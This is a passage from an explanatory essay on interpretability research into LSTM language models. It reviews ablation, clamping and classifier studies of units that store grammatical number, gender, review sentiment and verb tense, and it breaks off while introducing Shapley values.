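Both units store grammatical number as a negative value, and their readout weights for the matching verb forms are also negative, so the product raises the correct verb's score. For example, with a cell state of −1, an open output gate and a readout weight of −2 for "greets", the singular unit would add about 1.5 to that word's score. Lakretz and colleagues found that the readout weights for singular and plural verbs formed two separate groups for units 776 and 988, but not for two arbitrary units they checked.

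The recordings also help explain why each ablation affected only one kind of subject. The singular unit writes little after a plural subject, so its value is already close to zero and setting it to zero changes little. The units store different information, but the clean division in the results is partly due to using zero as the replacement value.

### Unit 1150 and the timing of the gates

The gates of a number unit must respond to sentence structure, so that the unit stores the subject's number until the verb and releases it afterwards. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track syntax. They trained a linear model on the hidden states of all units to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", for example, this number rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are".

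The linear model explained 85% of the variance on new sentences. Ablating the small group of units with especially large weights in this model together reduced agreement accuracy across attractors more than ablating random groups of the same size did. The *p*-values were between less than 0.001 and 0.052, depending on the sentence type.

The cell state of one unit in this group, unit 1150, rose from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply right after the verb. This happened even when a clause with its own verb came between the two, so the drop was not simply a response to the next verb after the subject. The other units in the group showed no easily interpretable pattern.

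Unit 1150 also had unusually strong connections to both number units. The table gives each connection's *z*-score among all the recurrent weights into the same gate, after scaling each weight by the sending unit's highest activity.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When unit 1150 turns negative at the end of the dependency, the same weights push the gates the other way, so the number units can store something new. If the other inputs to a forget gate add up to zero, the gate would be 0.5 without unit 1150, and the number unit would retain only 6% of its value after four words. If unit 1150 adds 4 to the sum, the gate rises to 0.98 and the number unit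 retains 93%.

The weights and the timing are consistent with each other, but the ablations provide less support for this role. Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit on its own, including unit 1150, and no other unit had an effect comparable to that of the two number units. If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates, ablating it should do roughly as much damage as ablating the number units. Other units, or the gates' own constants, probably help protect the memory. The paper doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to ablate unit 1150 and record the gates of units 776 and 988.

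The two number units also connect to each other, with positive weights to both the input and forget gates. An active number unit has a negative value, so it tends to close the other unit's gates, which makes it less likely that both hold a number at once.

### Ten units that follow the last noun

The network still handled short sentences well without either number unit, so it had to store number elsewhere too. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell states of all other units when the network read the subject. They then applied the same classifier to later words in sentences whose attractor had the opposite number.

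The classifier's AUC was high until the word before the attractor and fell to zero around the attractor. An AUC of zero means the classifier was wrong every time. This happened because the units had switched to the number of the new noun. By contrast, classifiers trained on either number unit alone stayed accurate throughout.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units with this behaviour in the second layer and called them short-range units. Ablating the ten together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten did (1,000 groups, *p* < 0.01). Ablating the two number units along with them also reduced accuracy significantly. The paper doesn't give the size of either drop, so it isn't clear how much of the short-range ability depends on these ten units.

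The short-range units may also cause some of the intact network's errors. When the network chose the wrong verb form, the number units nearly always still encoded the correct number. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that the short-range units, which by then encode the attractor's number, sometimes outweigh the number units, but left this for later work.

This interference makes the 54.2% in the first table harder to explain. In "the boy near the cars", the short-range units favour a plural verb, and ablating unit 988 removes the main source of singular information. If nothing else contributed, accuracy should be close to zero. Something else in the network must favour the singular in about half of these sentences.

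### Searching for groups of units

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, used optimisation to search the same English model for a small set of units, and a replacement value for each, that would make the model prefer the opposite verb form. This avoided both testing units one at a time and fixing the replacement value at zero.

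With the replacement applied at every word, an average of 3.3 units was enough to reverse the model's preference in 99.3% of sentences. The search was run 25 times.

| Unit | Layer | Share of runs that selected it |
|---|---|---|
| 776 | 2 | 100% |
| 79 | 1 | 100% |
| 498 | 1 | 100% |
| 630 | 1 | 56% |
| 988 | 2 | 44% |
| 224 | 1 | 32% |

A different method therefore found both number units again, which is good evidence that they are important. It also found four units in the first layer, where the 2019 ablations had found none. This makes sense because a noun's number has to pass through the first layer to reach the second. However, the search was for units that can change the verb, and holding a unit at a chosen value may change the verb even if the network hardly relies on that unit in normal operation.

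De Cao and colleagues also tried changing the hidden states only once, at the subject. This took about five units and reversed 88.8% of the preferences, and none of the selected units was 776 or 988. They suggested that the selected units start the memory rather than maintain it. Units 776 and 988 could also be absent because replacing a number unit's hidden state at one step leaves its cell state intact, so the unit can still pass on the original number when the verb is due.

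To check whether the units had other functions, De Cao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions at other positions in the sentence. The search still found about as many units and was about as successful, so they concluded that the units play no other discernible role. However, they measured the penalty on artificial sentences with fixed structures, so they would have missed a function that matters only in other kinds of text. Similarly, ablation on an agreement task can show that the network needs a unit for agreement but can't rule out other uses.

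### Twenty Italian models

The 20 Italian models that Lakretz and colleagues studied in 2021 were Gulordava's Italian model and 19 new copies with different starting weights. Italian suits this test better than English because it has separate forms for the plural, the infinitive, and the verbs used with "I" and "you". English uses "greet" for all of these, so "greet" is far more common than "greets".

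For sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were ablated, and every model reached chance after fewer than four ablations. Ablating more units lowered average accuracy to around 10%, so the models chose the singular verb in most of these sentences. Accuracy was consistently higher for singular subjects with plural attractors, both before and after ablation.

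In 19 of the 20 models, the unit whose ablation was most damaging had the same gate pattern as the English number units. Its input gate opened at the subject and closed afterwards, while its forget gate stayed high until the verb. In 7 of these 19 models, the unit represented number with two signs, such as positive values for plural and negative values for singular. In the other 12, it used one sign, with a large value for one grammatical number and a value near zero for the other. Unit 815 in Gulordava's Italian model uses two signs, which fits with its ablation lowering accuracy for both singular and plural subjects.

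Each unit's contribution also fell quickly with its rank. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied the readout weights of the ten most damaging units in Gulordava's Italian model by each unit's average activity just before the verb. Only the first four units clearly separated singular from plural verbs. The second unit stored the subject's number less reliably than the first, and the third showed no clear long-range storage.

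The researchers then tested gender agreement, as in "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), where the adjective must be masculine. Removing three units lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with feminine attractors and to 52% for the reverse. In Gulordava's Italian model, removing unit 1100 did the most damage. This unit stored the subject's gender from the noun until the adjective.

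The replication makes it unlikely that specialised agreement units are peculiar to one English model. But all 20 models had the same architecture and training text, so it is weaker evidence about whether a different design would produce such units. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that the gates encourage local codes, because each gate acts on the memory of only one unit.

### A prediction about nested sentences

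If a network has only a few units that can carry number past an attractor, it should have trouble when two subjects are waiting for their verbs at once. Consider the following sentence:

*The son that the girls near the father love avoids the farmer.*

The outer dependency connects "son" to "avoids", and the inner one connects "girls" to "love". When the network reaches "girls", its number units already hold the singular number of "son". The short-range units can store the plural briefly, but they switch to singular at "father". Both kinds of unit then wrongly favour "loves". After the inner clause, the number units still hold the right number for "avoids".

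Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, even though the outer verb is farther from its subject. They compared such sentences with three simpler types. In "the son that the girls love avoids", no noun separates "girls" from "love", so the short-range units might be enough. In the other two types, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, as in "the son says that the girls near the father love".

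Gulordava's Italian model behaved largely as predicted. It made almost no errors when one dependency finished before the next began. In nested sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it did better than chance on the outer verb. On the inner verb, it made many errors but stayed above chance when the verb was adjacent to its subject. When another noun came between them, it fell below chance and usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. In recordings, unit 815 held the outer subject's number throughout the nested clause, and reset between the two clauses in the sentences without nesting.

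This test supports the proposed mechanism in a way that the ablations alone could not, because the mechanism predicted a specific failure in the intact network. Distance doesn't explain the failure, since the outer dependency is longer. Nested sentences are rare in the training text, which could also make them difficult. The two explanations are compatible, though, because their rarity may be why the network never developed a second long-term store.

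Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 Italian-speaking students to see whether people have a similar limit. The students read sentences one word every half second and pressed a key when they noticed an error. Like the network, they missed more agreement errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differed in number. But adding a noun inside the inner clause did not make this effect significantly larger, so the second prediction failed. The students were also just above chance on the hardest inner verbs (*p* = 0.028), where the network was below chance.

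The comparison was not entirely equal, because the network predicted the next word without any practice, whereas the students had 40 training trials and received feedback after every answer. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, raised this objection to comparisons between people and models on nested sentences. His reanalysis of human data suggests that people may not do better than chance on the difficult structures at first, and he found that large language models may match people when given a short prompt. These results weaken the contrast between people and networks, but they don't affect the explanation of the LSTM's errors.

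Transformers, which have no LSTM-style cell state, may not share all of these difficulties. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight transformer language models in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* and found them nearly perfect on inner dependencies without an intervening noun.

### Singular and masculine as default values

When Lakretz and colleagues removed enough units from the Italian models, the models mostly predicted singular verbs for plural subjects. They took this to mean that the network predicts a singular verb by default, unless it has evidence for a plural one. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had already proposed such a default for Gulordava's English model, without ablating any units.

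Their method, a version of contextual decomposition, divides every cell state and hidden state into a part that comes from a chosen source, such as the subject, and a part that comes from everything else. Calculating the verb scores from only the first part shows which verb form that source favours. The source can also be the constants in the gates and the candidate. The table gives the percentage accuracy for sentences like "the boy near the cars greets".

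| Subject | Attractor | Whole network | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural | Plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The constants alone favoured the singular almost every time. The subject's contribution alone was enough for perfect accuracy with plural subjects, but not with singular ones. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that the network needs explicit evidence to predict a plural verb and otherwise defaults to the singular.

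This default doesn't simply reflect how common the verb forms are, because the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones. The constants in the output layer favoured plural verbs on average, so two parts of the network had opposite biases.

Some of the numbers depend heavily on how the method divides credit between sources. When Jumelet and colleagues removed the constants' contribution, accuracy for singular subjects with singular attractors was 72.7% in the final version of the analysis but 14.8% in an earlier version that gave the constants more credit. The figures in the last column of the table are more reliable, because they were nearly the same in both versions.

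A default lets a single plural unit handle both grammatical numbers. In this toy example, a positive total means a plural verb and a negative total means a singular one. The default contributes −1, the short-range units contribute 0.5 in the direction of the last noun, and a one-signed plural unit contributes 3 after a plural subject.

| Subject | Attractor | Default | Short-range units | Plural unit | Total | Total without the plural unit |
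|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Singular | Plural | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Plural | Singular | −1 | −0.5 | +3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Plural | Plural | −1 | +0.5 | +3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The intact toy network is right in all four cases, and ablating its plural unit makes it choose the singular every time. The Italian models behaved similarly. The English model matches less well, since ablating unit 776 left its accuracy at 48.0% rather than near zero. Its output layer's bias towards plural verbs may have offset the singular default.

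The ablations are weaker evidence for a default than they seem. In a one-signed plural unit, zero is roughly the value the unit takes after a singular subject. Setting it to zero therefore gives the rest of the network the usual signal for a singular subject, and we would expect more singular verbs even without a default. This can't easily explain why accuracy also fell below chance in the models whose top unit uses two signs, because zero lies between that unit's two values. But some lower-ranked units in those models may use one sign, as the second unit in Gulordava's Italian model does. The analysis by Jumelet and colleagues avoids this problem because it replaces no values.

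They found a similar default for gender in English pronouns. The constants in the gates and in the output layer both favoured "he" over "she". When a sentence mentioned two people with stereotypically female jobs, the model still preferred "he" in 84.6% of cases. When both people were unambiguously female, such as a bride, the figure was 1.2%. Here the default was also the more common form, since "he" appeared nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

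### Gender units in French

French provides a stricter test of gender agreement than English pronouns, because every French noun has a gender, which speakers generally can't infer from the noun's meaning. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) showed that an LSTM can reliably predict gender agreement in French over long distances. In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (2025), they trained eight models on French Wikipedia and ablated each model's 1,300 units one at a time to find those responsible.

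The ablation tests covered adjectives, as in "la robe est bleue" ("the dress is blue"), and past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"). Some sentences had up to 11 words between the noun and the word that must agree with it, and others had an attractor of the opposite gender. In some sentences with attractors, ablating a single unit lowered accuracy by more than 40%. The same units mattered for adjectives and participles, which suggests that they store gender in a form the network can use for more than one kind of word.

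The paper's summary reports one to five critical units per model, but the results section gives two or three and the table of units lists one to three. The count probably depends on how many sentence types a unit must affect to count as critical. In the model that Sukumaran and colleagues describe in most detail, unit 1098 mattered for gender with both singular and plural nouns, unit 870 only with plural nouns, and unit 958 in longer sentences or those with attractors. The plots for this model also show significant effects for other units, including 777, 917 and 987, in particular sentence types.

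In recordings, the gender units became active at the noun and often kept a steady cell state until the adjective or participle. Sukumaran and colleagues interpreted unit 958 as a syntax unit because it kept information about structure across the clause. The evidence for this is less complete than for unit 1150 in the English model, whose weights to the number units' gates also indicate how it could act on them.

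Ablation disrupted agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues related this to the default proposed by Jumelet and colleagues. If masculine is the default, the network needs specialised units mainly to recognise feminine nouns, and ablating one leaves masculine agreement largely intact. They also suggested that many units might store masculine gender redundantly. A third possibility, as with number, is that a gender unit's value is near zero for masculine nouns, so setting it to zero would mostly harm feminine agreement.

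The Italian models showed no such default for gender, even though they also had gender units. This could be because a masculine default is more useful in French, which often forms the feminine by adding to the masculine, as in "bleu" and "bleue", whereas Italian usually marks both genders with an ending, as in "basso" and "bassa".

*Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) found evidence for a masculine default in French without using ablation. It studied how language models and native French speakers learn the gender of new nouns from very few examples. Both the models and the speakers showed a bias towards the masculine.

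## The sentiment unit: fixing its value and deleting it

The best-known LSTM unit stores whether a product review is positive or negative. The researchers who found it concluded from recordings that this one unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. They could also make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the unit's value. Two years later, another group trained a sentiment classifier on the network's activations without that unit, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. The two groups drew very different conclusions about the unit, but their measurements don't contradict each other.

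### A language model of Amazon reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The reviews totaled 38 billion bytes, and one pass through them took about a month on four graphics processors. The network received no sentiment labels during this training.

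It had one layer of 4,096 units and was a multiplicative LSTM, or mLSTM, a design that Krause, Murray and colleagues (2016), in *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling*, had proposed. In an mLSTM, the gates and candidates receive an intermediate list of numbers in place of the previous hidden states $h_{t-1}$:

$$m_t = (W^{mx}x_t)\odot(W^{mh}h_{t-1})$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The first factor depends only on the current character and the second is a mixture of the old hidden states, so each character rescales the mixture differently before it reaches the gates. The equations for the cell state and the hidden state stay the same. An mLSTM has five square matrices of recurrent weights, one more than a standard LSTM, which makes about 84 million recurrent weights for 4,096 units.

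Krause and colleagues expected this design to recover faster from surprising characters. In their tests, the mLSTM's average loss on the character after a surprising one was 2.26 bits, compared with 2.48 for a two-layer LSTM, although the two did about equally well on the surprising character itself.

The mLSTM design makes the weights harder to interpret. Lakretz and colleagues could look up a fixed weight from unit 1150 to a number unit's forget gate, but in an mLSTM the strength of such a connection changes with every character. Researchers can still record, clamp and ablate a unit's hidden state as they would in a standard LSTM.

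### One unit compared with all 4,096

Radford and colleagues ran the trained network over labelled reviews and recorded tanh(*c*) for every unit after the last character. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these 4,096 numbers to predict whether each review was positive. It reached 91.8% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, outperforming every earlier system.

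The classifier used an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. When Radford and colleagues inspected the remaining weights, one unit stood out. On full-length IMDB film reviews, a histogram of this unit's final values had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that the unit represents almost all the sentiment information the model retains, and OpenAI's blog post about the model, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), likewise describes it as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

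That conclusion doesn't follow from the two accuracies. If many other units carry the same information as the first, adding them to the classifier will improve it very little. An L1 penalty can also exaggerate how concentrated the information is, because when several inputs are strongly correlated, it tends to give most of the weight to one of them and little or none to the rest.

Sentiment units have appeared in more than one training run. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a 2018 conference, adds a second model whose best single unit reached 92.42% on IMDB. In *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Freiburg, Denk (2018) found a sentiment unit in a standard LSTM trained on 20 million reviews, so such a unit can form without the multiplicative design. Denk found no sentiment unit after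 training on 0.2 million reviews, and no unit for the mood of song lyrics in models trained on about 58,000 songs.

A single dominant unit doesn't appear for every kind of data either. In *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment* (2021), an mLSTM with 4,096 units learned to predict music, and an L1-penalised classifier of the music's sentiment used 161 of those units.

### Text generated with the unit held at +1 or −1

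A language model can write text by repeatedly choosing the next character from its own predictions and reading that character as input. Radford and colleagues had their model write this way while they held the sentiment unit's hidden state at +1 or −1 at every step. Their evidence is a table of ten samples, five for each value. With the unit at +1, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" With the unit at −1, it wrote about broken products and wasted money, but some of these reviews also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggested that the praise might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

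Because of the same imbalance, the model would probably write mostly positive reviews without clamping, so the positive samples are weak evidence. The negative samples are more informative, but ten samples are too few to show how often the clamp works, and the table has no samples from the unclamped model for comparison.

The values +1 and −1 are also the limits of the hidden state's range. The histogram doesn't show how close the unit normally comes to them, because it plots the cell state, not the hidden state. If the hidden state is usually around ±0.2, the clamp sends the rest of the network a signal five times stronger than normal at every character.

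Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of fixing the sentiment unit's value. They gave language models 1,000 real reviews from each of two websites as starting text, generated 20 new reviews from each review, and used a separate classifier with about 96% accuracy to check whether the sentiment stayed the same. One model was a plain mLSTM, and another was an mLSTM with 4,096 units whose sentiment unit they held at +1 or −1 to match the original review's sentiment.

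| Source of the reviews | Plain mLSTM | Sentiment unit held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.2 ± 0.7% | 70.7 ± 1.3% |
| Yelp | 71.0 ± 1.3% | 70.1 ± 1.2% |

The second number in each cell is the standard error. On Amazon reviews, clamping raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, about five times the standard error of the difference. On Yelp reviews, it made no detectable difference. Clamping did not bring both rates close to the classifier's limit of 96%, so the unit did not work reliably as the "direct dial" for the sentiment of generated text that OpenAI had described.

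The averages may hide a large difference between the two directions. If half the original reviews were positive, success rates of 95% for positive reviews and 46% for negative ones would also average about 70.7%. The bias in the training data makes such a gap plausible. Separate rates for the two values would show whether the clamp can reliably produce negative reviews.

### Deleting the unit from a classifier

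In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information. They used the original model's weights and trained classifiers on its final cell states, using all the units, every unit except the sentiment unit, or the sentiment unit alone. The table gives accuracy in percent. MR and CR are sets of short film and product reviews.

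| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. Accuracy on SST rose by 0.11 points, but that is about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000, so it is not evidence that the unit was harmful.

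The last row also weakens the original claim. Radford and colleagues based it on IMDB, where the unit alone comes closest to matching the full set. On SST, using only the sentiment unit raises the error rate from 8.24% to 11.48%, which is 39% more mistakes.

Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units. Most of them were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 units out of 4,096 includes the sentiment unit only 2.4% of the time, so its presence can't explain this result. Many units must carry some information about sentiment, which a classifier can combine, much as the 100 weak units in the earlier example together matched one strong unit. The sentiment unit could still be unusual, though, because each classifier it was compared with used 100 units.

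The paper also reports deleting units cumulatively, starting with those with the highest classifier weights, and finding that the remaining 100 or so still matched the sentiment unit. This would be impressive if those 100 were the least useful units, but the paper doesn't say whether the ranking ignored the weights' signs. If it didn't, the last 100 units were those with the most strongly negative weights, which are among the most useful.

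They also deleted each of the 4,096 units in turn and retrained the classifier each time. The best accuracy was 92.15%, and they concluded that some units hinder the classifier. But that is only about seven more correct sentences than with all the units, and the best of 4,096 attempts could easily be that much better by chance.

### One added word

Radford and colleagues noticed that the unit's value follows the sentiment of the most recent text. OpenAI's visualisation shows large shifts in the value at words like "best" and "horrendous", and further shifts at the ends of phrases and sentences. A value recorded after the last character might therefore depend too much on how the review ends.

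Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review, without retraining the classifiers. They compared classifiers that used the final cell states of all the units with classifiers that used each unit's average over the whole text, again for all the units.

| Test | SST, final state | SST, average | IMDB, final state | IMDB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
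| No added word | 91.76 | 88.03 | 92.28 | 92.82 |
| "Wonderful" added once | 52.17 | 89.13 | 91.16 | 92.87 |
| "Terrible" added once | 72.16 | 89.02 | 90.69 | 92.91 |
| Ten positive words added | – | – | 50.30 | 89.73 |
| Ten negative words added | – | – | 53.17 | 92.68 |

About half the SST sentences are positive, so an accuracy of 52.17% is roughly what a classifier would achieve by calling everything positive. One word added at the end almost completely overrode the rest of the sentence. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and it took ten added words to have a similar effect on them.

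This is a serious weakness in a review classifier, but it makes sense for a language model. Someone who has just written "Wonderful" will probably continue with something positive, whatever they wrote before, so the current sentiment is more useful for predicting the next character than an average over the whole review. The test therefore suggests that the unit tracks the sentiment at the current point in the text rather than the reviewer's overall opinion, though the two often agree.

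### Why the results are compatible

Donnelly and Roegiest changed which units the classifier could use, but did not change the language model. Like other tests that involve retraining, theirs shows that the remaining units contain enough information for the classifier, but it does not show which units the language model uses to predict text.

As a simplified example, suppose three language models read the same positive review. In each, the sentiment unit has a hidden state of 0.8, and the average of a group of weaker units is also 0.8. The models differ only in how strongly their output depends on the sentiment unit and on the weaker group. The last three columns give the log-odds of "great" over "awful" as the next word.

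| Model | Weight on the unit | Weight on the group | Intact | Unit set to 0 | Unit held at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The activations are the same in all three models, so a classifier trained on them gives the same results for each model, and so does a classifier trained without the sentiment unit. The tests by Donnelly and Roegiest therefore can't distinguish model A, which depends completely on the unit, from model C, which doesn't use it.

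Clamping rules out model C, where the unit has no influence, but it can't easily distinguish A from B when the model writes its own text. Suppose model B starts writing with the unit held at −0.8 while the weaker units are still neutral. The log-odds are −1, so the odds favor "awful" by 2.7 to 1. After a few negative words, the weaker units respond to the text and become negative too, and the odds rise to 7.4 to 1. The finished review may be thoroughly negative even though the clamped unit contributes only half of the effect, so generated samples can make a unit's influence look larger than it is.

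Clamping the unit while the model reads a fixed text would avoid this feedback, because the text stays positive whatever the model predicts. In the example, the log-odds would be −2 in model A and 0 in model B.

### Removing the unit while the language model runs

An ordinary mean ablation of the unit while the language model reads new reviews would settle how much the network depends on it. Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest reported this test, and nobody else appears to have published one for this unit.

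Averaging the loss over all characters could hide the effect, as with any specialised unit. In "the screen is br", the next letter depends heavily on whether the reviewer is about to write "brilliant" or "broken", but after "brillia" it hardly depends on sentiment. The test should concentrate on places where the next letter depends heavily on sentiment.

It also needs a comparison with other units, and Chien and colleagues provide a suitable template. They measured how much ablating the controller units changed the probability of the actual next word, and compared this with the change from ablating the same number of random units, averaged over 100 batches of Wikipedia text.

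The same experiment could also show whether the other 4,095 units can track sentiment without the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only after the network had finished reading, so any of the others may have received information about sentiment from it through the recurrent weights. Training a classifier on the other units' values, recorded while the sentiment unit is ablated, would test this. If accuracy stayed near 91%, the information would be truly redundant.

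Researchers have done comparable experiments on transformers using directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted combination of many units, and removing it subtracts that combination from the model's activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) removed sentiment directions at every word and layer while the model classified text. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers shrank by 71%, and accuracy fell to 62%. Removing random directions changed each measure by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the transformer relied on those directions for the task, but it doesn't show whether the mLSTM relies on its sentiment unit.

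A fair comparison with random units also has to account for the size of the change. The sentiment unit takes values far from its average, so replacing it with the average may disturb the network more than replacing a unit whose value barely changes. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which studies emotion-related directions in language models, addresses this by scaling each removal to match the size of a random one. It also describes its steering results as showing "behavioral sensitivity, not that the model normally relies on these directions". The same caution applies to the reviews that Radford and colleagues generated by fixing the sentiment unit's value.

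### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, combined ablation with clamping and reported success rates for the clamps. They trained LSTMs to translate United Nations documents from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. In each model, an encoder with two layers of 500 units processed the English sentence, and a decoder produced the translation, drawing on the encoder's hidden states at every word through a mechanism called attention.

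To find important units without deciding in advance what they might represent, Bau and colleagues compared encoders from different training runs. They reasoned that if a unit in one model correlates strongly with a unit in another, both models have probably learned something useful. They ranked the 500 units in the top layer by this correlation, then removed groups of them by setting them to zero. They measured the effect on translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. In an English–Spanish model, removing the 50 highest-ranked units lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by 2 to 3.

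They zeroed the units after the encoder had read the whole sentence, so the ablation affected what the decoder received without changing the encoder's own processing. It measures how much the decoder depends on these units, but not what they contributed to other encoder units while the encoder was reading the sentence.

For the clamping experiments, Bau and colleagues looked for the unit that best predicted the tense of the translated verb. They then changed its value only at the English verb, to

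$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

Here μ₁ is the unit's average for the original tense and μ₂ is its average for the desired one. Setting β to −1 gives exactly μ₂, and a more negative β goes beyond it. With the best β, changing this one unit turned past into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. The table shows the tense of the translated verb after the change.

| Original tense | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total |
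|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 |

The original tense survived in only 7% of cases in the first row and 8% in the second. In most failures, the English verb no longer corresponded to any word with a tense, which happened in 25% and 42% of cases. Bau and colleagues count these as partial successes. The clamp may not have caused some of them, because translators often turn verbs into nouns. Counting the same changes in the unmodified translations would show how many.

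This is much stronger evidence of influence than a table of samples. The English sentence also limits the feedback that complicates free generation, because the decoder keeps receiving the encoder's other values, which were computed from a sentence in the original tense. But Bau and colleagues did not remove the tense unit alone and measure how often the model then got the tense wrong, so their results don't show how much the model normally depends on it.

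Some of their individual examples also use values far outside the range from −1 to 1 that a hidden state can take. To change "supported" to the present tense, they set the tense unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. These examples show that the decoder responds to the unit in the expected direction, but they don't show that a value within that range would change the tense.

Number and gender were harder to control than tense. Changing the five best units for each property succeeded in at most 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender, and modifying more units did not help. Bau and colleagues suggested that the models encode these properties across more units than they use for tense.

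High selectivity did not guarantee control either. In an English–Spanish model, unit 120 detected plural nouns with an F₁ score of 0.87. (F₁ combines the share of plural nouns detected with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The tense unit that Bau and colleagues describe in an English–Arabic model scored only 0.56. These scores aren't strictly comparable because the models and tasks differ. Still, a researcher who had only the units' recorded activations would probably have expected number to be easier to control than tense.

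## Why one unit may not reveal the network's function

Deleting the sentiment unit from a classifier barely affected its performance, whereas ablating one number unit reduced agreement accuracy across an attractor to about chance. A single unit can therefore reveal far more about one function than about another, and much of the difference depends on what the other units do.

### Units that replace or depend on each other

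Suppose two units matter for a task in which guessing gives 50% accuracy and the intact network is always right. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from each ablation.

| | Without unit 1 | Without unit 2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The task needs both units | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When either of two units is enough for the task, ablating them one at a time suggests that neither matters. When the task needs both, the separate losses add up to 100 points, twice the loss from ablating the two together, so they can't be each unit's share of the performance.

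In an LSTM, two units that store the same noun's number can replace each other. Units can also depend on each other. If one unit stores the number and another keeps the first unit's forget gate open, the number is lost when either is ablated.

Redundancy can be easier to detect with log-odds than with accuracy. In the first section's example of two redundant units, zeroing one hidden state at the last step lowers the log-odds of "is" over "are" by 1.43 without changing the answer, and zeroing both lowers them by 2.87. The output scores are weighted sums of the hidden states, so direct effects on the log-odds always add together. Interactions appear when an ablation also covers earlier steps, because its effects then pass through gates and tanh functions. Measuring log-odds can still fail to reveal a backup unit that becomes active only after the first unit is ablated.

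Dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random share of the units at each step, can encourage redundancy. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, argued that dropout encourages a network to copy information, but only as many times as the dropout rate requires. They trained networks to memorise random labels for images of digits, with dropout rates of 10% to 30%. These networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate, and then became much more sensitive to ablation. In an LSTM trained with dropout on its hidden states, ablating one unit repeats a disturbance that the network has learned to withstand.

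### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. To apply it to a network, imagine switching the units on one by one and recording how much performance rises when unit *i* joins. The rise depends on which units are already on, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

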